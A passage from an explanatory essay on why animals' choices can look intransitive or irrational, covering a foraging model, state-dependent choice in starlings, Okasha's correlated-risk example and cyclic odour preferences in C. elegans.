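If A and B are present, the animal should eat B four times, for 32 units of energy instead of 20. If B and C are present, it should eat C first and then B twice, for 34 units instead of 32. If only A and C are present, it should eat A for 20 units, because C would give it 18 and leave it with nothing to eat for the last ten minutes. The best choices are therefore B over A, C over B, and A over C. Adding B to the last pair also changes the best choice from A to C, because the animal can eat B in the remaining time.

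The animal is coherent, because "C" covers two different options. C alone yields 18 units of energy, while C followed by B yields 34 and is possible only when B is present. A yields 20 and B yields 32, and the animal always takes the largest total available. The economist Herbert Gintis made this objection in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). He praised the paper but said its results were not surprising, since the animal really has more than three options. The model is still a useful warning to experimenters, who may not know which future the animal expects.

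The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the idea to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different amounts of time to finish, so the best one to buy depends on what else is for sale. A dealer could not run a money pump on the developer just by offering the houses in pairs. Advertising a house and then withdrawing it might work, but the developer would then lose money because of the false information.

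An animal's condition, like its surroundings, can make its choices look inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) reports experiments in which adding a poor third option changed starlings' choices between two others. The effect appeared or disappeared depending on whether the birds' state, such as their hunger, differed when the third option was present. A hungry bird and a well-fed one can value the same food differently without either being inconsistent.

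Other models depart from expected utility without producing a cycle. The philosopher Samir Okasha considered an animal that can have either 5 units of food for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1. Suppose each unit yields one offspring. If every animal's luck is independent, a large group that gambles multiplies by about 5 per generation. If they all share the same luck, as with a harsh winter, one good and one bad generation together multiply the group by 9, which is equivalent to 3 per generation. A third group that always has 4 offspring would therefore lose to the independent gamblers and beat those with shared luck, although each gambler has the same personal odds in both cases. No utility function based only on an animal's own number of offspring can fit the choices that selection favours here, but one based on its offspring relative to the rest of the population can, so whether this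 departs from expected utility also depends partly on how the outcomes are described. It is less clear that an animal could track how the rest of the population is doing.

Redescription is harder to apply to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out that different worms had different consistent rankings, and traced the cycle to smells affecting one another inside single sensory neurons. Two smells together may produce a different sensation from either alone, but nothing suggests that the worm gets something different in each pairing that would justify its choice.

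Such cycles seem to be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce in both human and animal data. The worm researchers also had to adjust the doses to produce a full cycle reliably. Wild worms may rarely meet those three smells at those strengths, and no known rival benefits from offering them in the right order. The inconsistency could have survived because it did the worms almost no harm.
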